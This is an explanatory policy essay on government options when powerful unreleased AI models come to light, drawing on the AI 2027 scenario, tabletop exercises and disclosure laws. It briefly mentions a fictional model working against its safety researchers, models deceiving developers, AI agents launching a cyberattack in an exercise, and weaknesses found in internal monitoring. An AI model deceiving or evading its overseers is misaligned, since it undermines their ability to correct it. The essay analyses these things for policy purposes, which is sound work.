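People's options would depend on how the news got out. When a developer announces a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, officials hear about the danger and a proposed remedy together. With a leak, they see documents an insider selected, and the company can dispute what those documents mean. An incident such as the Hugging Face breach shows that a system can do harm, but not what else it can do. People can also infer a model's existence from results such as the Riemann proof. A rival's spies may also find out first and keep quiet, as Soviet spies did during the Manhattan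 Project.

### A leak in October 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Early in 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its best model, Agent-2, and uses it to speed up its own research. A few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do, and so do Chinese spies, who steal it in February. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, but they do no serious damage. British officials don't learn about Agent-2, because their agreement with OpenBrain lets them see models before deployment and the company counts only outside release as deployment.

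In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model by September 2027, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that the model is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The public already distrusts AI, and a "massive backlash" follows. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House lets the project continue because China is only two months behind, but it sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee it. The scenario then has two alternative endings. OpenBrain races on in one and slows down in the other.

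This plot depends on one company having a long lead. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors are releasing models about as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two competitors just one month behind, which is closer to the real industry.

Events have departed from the story in other ways. The public heard about powerful unreleased models in the spring and summer of 2026, more than a year before the fictional leak, and no massive backlash followed, though no real leak has yet included a memo as alarming as the one about Agent-4. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos. The fictional White House tightens OpenBrain's security but never blocks a release, whereas the real one made Anthropic withdraw two models. The heads of the leading companies have called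 for a slowdown, which only the trailing companies want in the story.

For a while, the *AI 2027* scenario also looked too fast. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group changed its mind in November because of a study by METR, which had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose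 all its human researchers than its automated ones.

METR's figures are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its study omits the evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot check an important step in the best available estimate of how fast unreleased AI is improving.

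### What officials did in exercises

Researchers have also put officials and experts into invented crises to see what they would recommend. Rich Girven of RAND, an American research institute, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine such scenarios in about a year. The scenarios concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise closest to a sudden disclosure. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether either claim was true before they could decide how much time they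 had. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

European officials had similar trouble judging claims. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer. The players argued about whether this was a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second round, another company released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the players lost the leverage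 they had over the first developer.

More senior people have begun to take part in such exercises. In May 2026, officials from six federal agencies and leaders of AI laboratories played through a "cyber surprise" at a retreat in California, according to Sunnylands, the host. In July, members of two House committees joined an exercise in which an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played the Chinese government (CSIS's *Red Kraken*).

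These exercises are better for finding out what officials lack than for predicting what they would do, because players face no consequences for mistakes and the organisers decide what information the players get.

### Five options for a government

Governments would probably impose emergency restrictions first, because they already have the powers to do so, such as the export controls that the United States applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Officials can also lift a restriction if they turn out to be wrong. But cutting off customers does not stop the company from using the model itself, which is the danger in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, safety researchers ask for a halt to internal use, and their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a halt could give China the lead. A real government would hear the same objections, and it would also need a way to check that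 the company had obeyed.

Officials with doubts about the company might take control of the project, which would let them see everything and set its priorities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project keep checking whether it can control systems more intelligent than humans, and stay able to change course if it cannot. In a fictional scenario about a company called OpenBrain, the president considers nationalising it in February 2027, but advisers from the technology industry persuade him that this would ruin its work.

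Nationalisation would leave the government dependent on the same engineers, and a single project would be an obvious target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese parts that could conceal surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. The deepest political objection is that nationalisation would transfer control of the model from a company's chief executive to a president, and the public would still have little control over it.

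A government that finds itself behind may prefer a crash programme, as Stalin did. Such a programme needs no foreign partner and could bring jobs and contracts at home. Players in the RAND exercise often favoured public investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for American laboratories. But officials would be responding to an estimate of what the rival has, and the missile gap showed how wrong such estimates can be. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee in 2025 that countries' beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology itself, and that a race might cause the conflict it was meant to deter. A crash programme may also start too late. In *AI 2027*, China gives almost all its computing power to one company and still advances only half as fast as OpenBrain.

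If a government cannot catch up, it may try to slow the leader down, for example through the relatively mild step of restricting chip exports. In the story, the Pentagon also plans attacks on Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Sabotage might delay the leader by a few months, but it could start a war, possibly with a country wrongly blamed for the sabotage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself.

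Negotiation makes most sense if both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual work) from 2030 to 2040. Each country would move nearly all its AI chips to licensed data centres. Auditors from the other country would check that the monitoring equipment there was working, and other auditors would track new chips as they left the factories. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the deal would not need a world authority, because each country would regulate its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the case that inspection is practical. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the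 cost of a new data centre.

Lack of time is an obstacle to a treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, but the team that wrote the plan now expects automated researchers in 2027. The leading country also has the least reason to negotiate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese diplomats raise the idea of a treaty without success.

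A government would probably combine several of these options. It can impose restrictions and spend money without anyone else's agreement, so those steps are likely to come within weeks. An agreement with a rival would come much later, if at all, and the earlier spending might make it harder to reach.

### Ways to avoid the surprise

Under several proposals, a few prepared people would get the news before everyone else. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on a practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

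The process begins when a finder, such as a developer or an outside researcher, discovers that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into the control systems of power stations. The finder reports this to a coordinator, a government office that collects such reports and picks out the serious ones. The coordinator then alerts defenders, the agencies and companies able to act. They assess the threat, repair what they can and perhaps use the model to search for weaknesses. The public gets the details only afterwards.

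Project Glasswing worked much like this, except that Anthropic was both finder and coordinator and chose the defenders itself. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to appoint the coordinator. They found that nobody in the American government was clearly responsible for some new risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. Their process suits those risks less well, since defenders can patch a power station's software but may have no patch for a model that is deceiving its developer. The process also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach.

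What may be a larger example came in early December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Defenders thus had instructions before outsiders clearly understood what had prompted them.

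Companies may not report anything if their competitors stay silent. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers exchange information about risks and safeguards, and that only those who contribute receive any. Companies would give details of how they train their models only to the government.

Early news is of little use to officials who have no plan. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends writing contingency plans for particular AI crises so that officials can act faster. It also recommends putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of AI risks across the federal government, funding it adequately, and preparing a compulsory system of testing and reporting in case the voluntary one fails. Based on the European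 exercises, Shamir and colleagues similarly concluded that governments need their own experts to test models and should agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis.

China has gone further in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September divide AI incidents into four levels of severity and describe what companies should do before, during and after one. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) judges that measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. China's rules concentrate on harmful content and on services already open to the public.

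### What companies must disclose about unreleased models

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicted that the companies building the most advanced AI systems would be the first to use them, and found almost no rules covering this internal use. This matters, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), because internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, sometimes including the ability to change code or start training new models. Public models attract complaints and attention from journalists and researchers, but regulators may learn that an internal model exists only if its developer tells them.

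Some laws now cover part of this gap.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Regular summaries, for a state office, of catastrophic risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A public report on a model that stays inside the company; the test data behind the summaries |
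| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | A list of each developer's internal models; protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, even before release | A detailed report on a model until it reaches the market |
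| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Early access for officials before a planned release | Models that a company does not plan to release |

SB 53, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the first state law designed for potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, protects employees who report such risks. Its main weakness is that it requires a public report only before a company makes a new model available to third parties (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If the company never does so, the public gets no report. California's emergency office receives the summaries of internal risk in confidence. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state law provides for independent checks.

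One provision of the European code asks developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest current level of risk, so that authorities can prepare. However, developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, and an internal model can change every week.

No federal law requires an American company to disclose an unreleased model. The testing bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would not have changed this, because according to Kwon and Casper its penalties would apply only once a company released a system to outsiders. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding those laws would generally take an act of Congress.

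Two episodes show the effect of a legal duty to report incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them later said the company had refused to answer. But when researchers exposed the agents' posts on the German wiki, OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

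### The price of early openness

Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet. If one reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Details of its safeguards could help attackers, or even a model with unintended aims, get around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies publish short summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Such access can be valuable; for example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses.

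This arrangement protects fairly well against attacks, because the public rarely needs the technical details that would help attackers. But it reduces trust, since people in redaction experiments by Nyhan and colleagues found documents less convincing when they could see that something was missing.

Racing is harder to avoid because the most informative fact for the public, how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, is also the one most likely to make competitors hurry. Lifland and colleagues treat METR's estimate as a reason to pause, but it could also lead a rival company or government to spend more.

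The worry that disclosure could start a race has some historical support, since the bombing of Hiroshima prompted Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb. But Stalin was reacting to a demonstration of power by a country that had told him almost nothing. An early warning about a model's dangers, with an offer to let others check them, would be much less threatening. The case for openness is therefore strongest for incidents, safeguards and the existence of a dangerous model, and weakest for the methods used to build it. The case for publishing the pace of internal research is less clear, though governments at least should know it.
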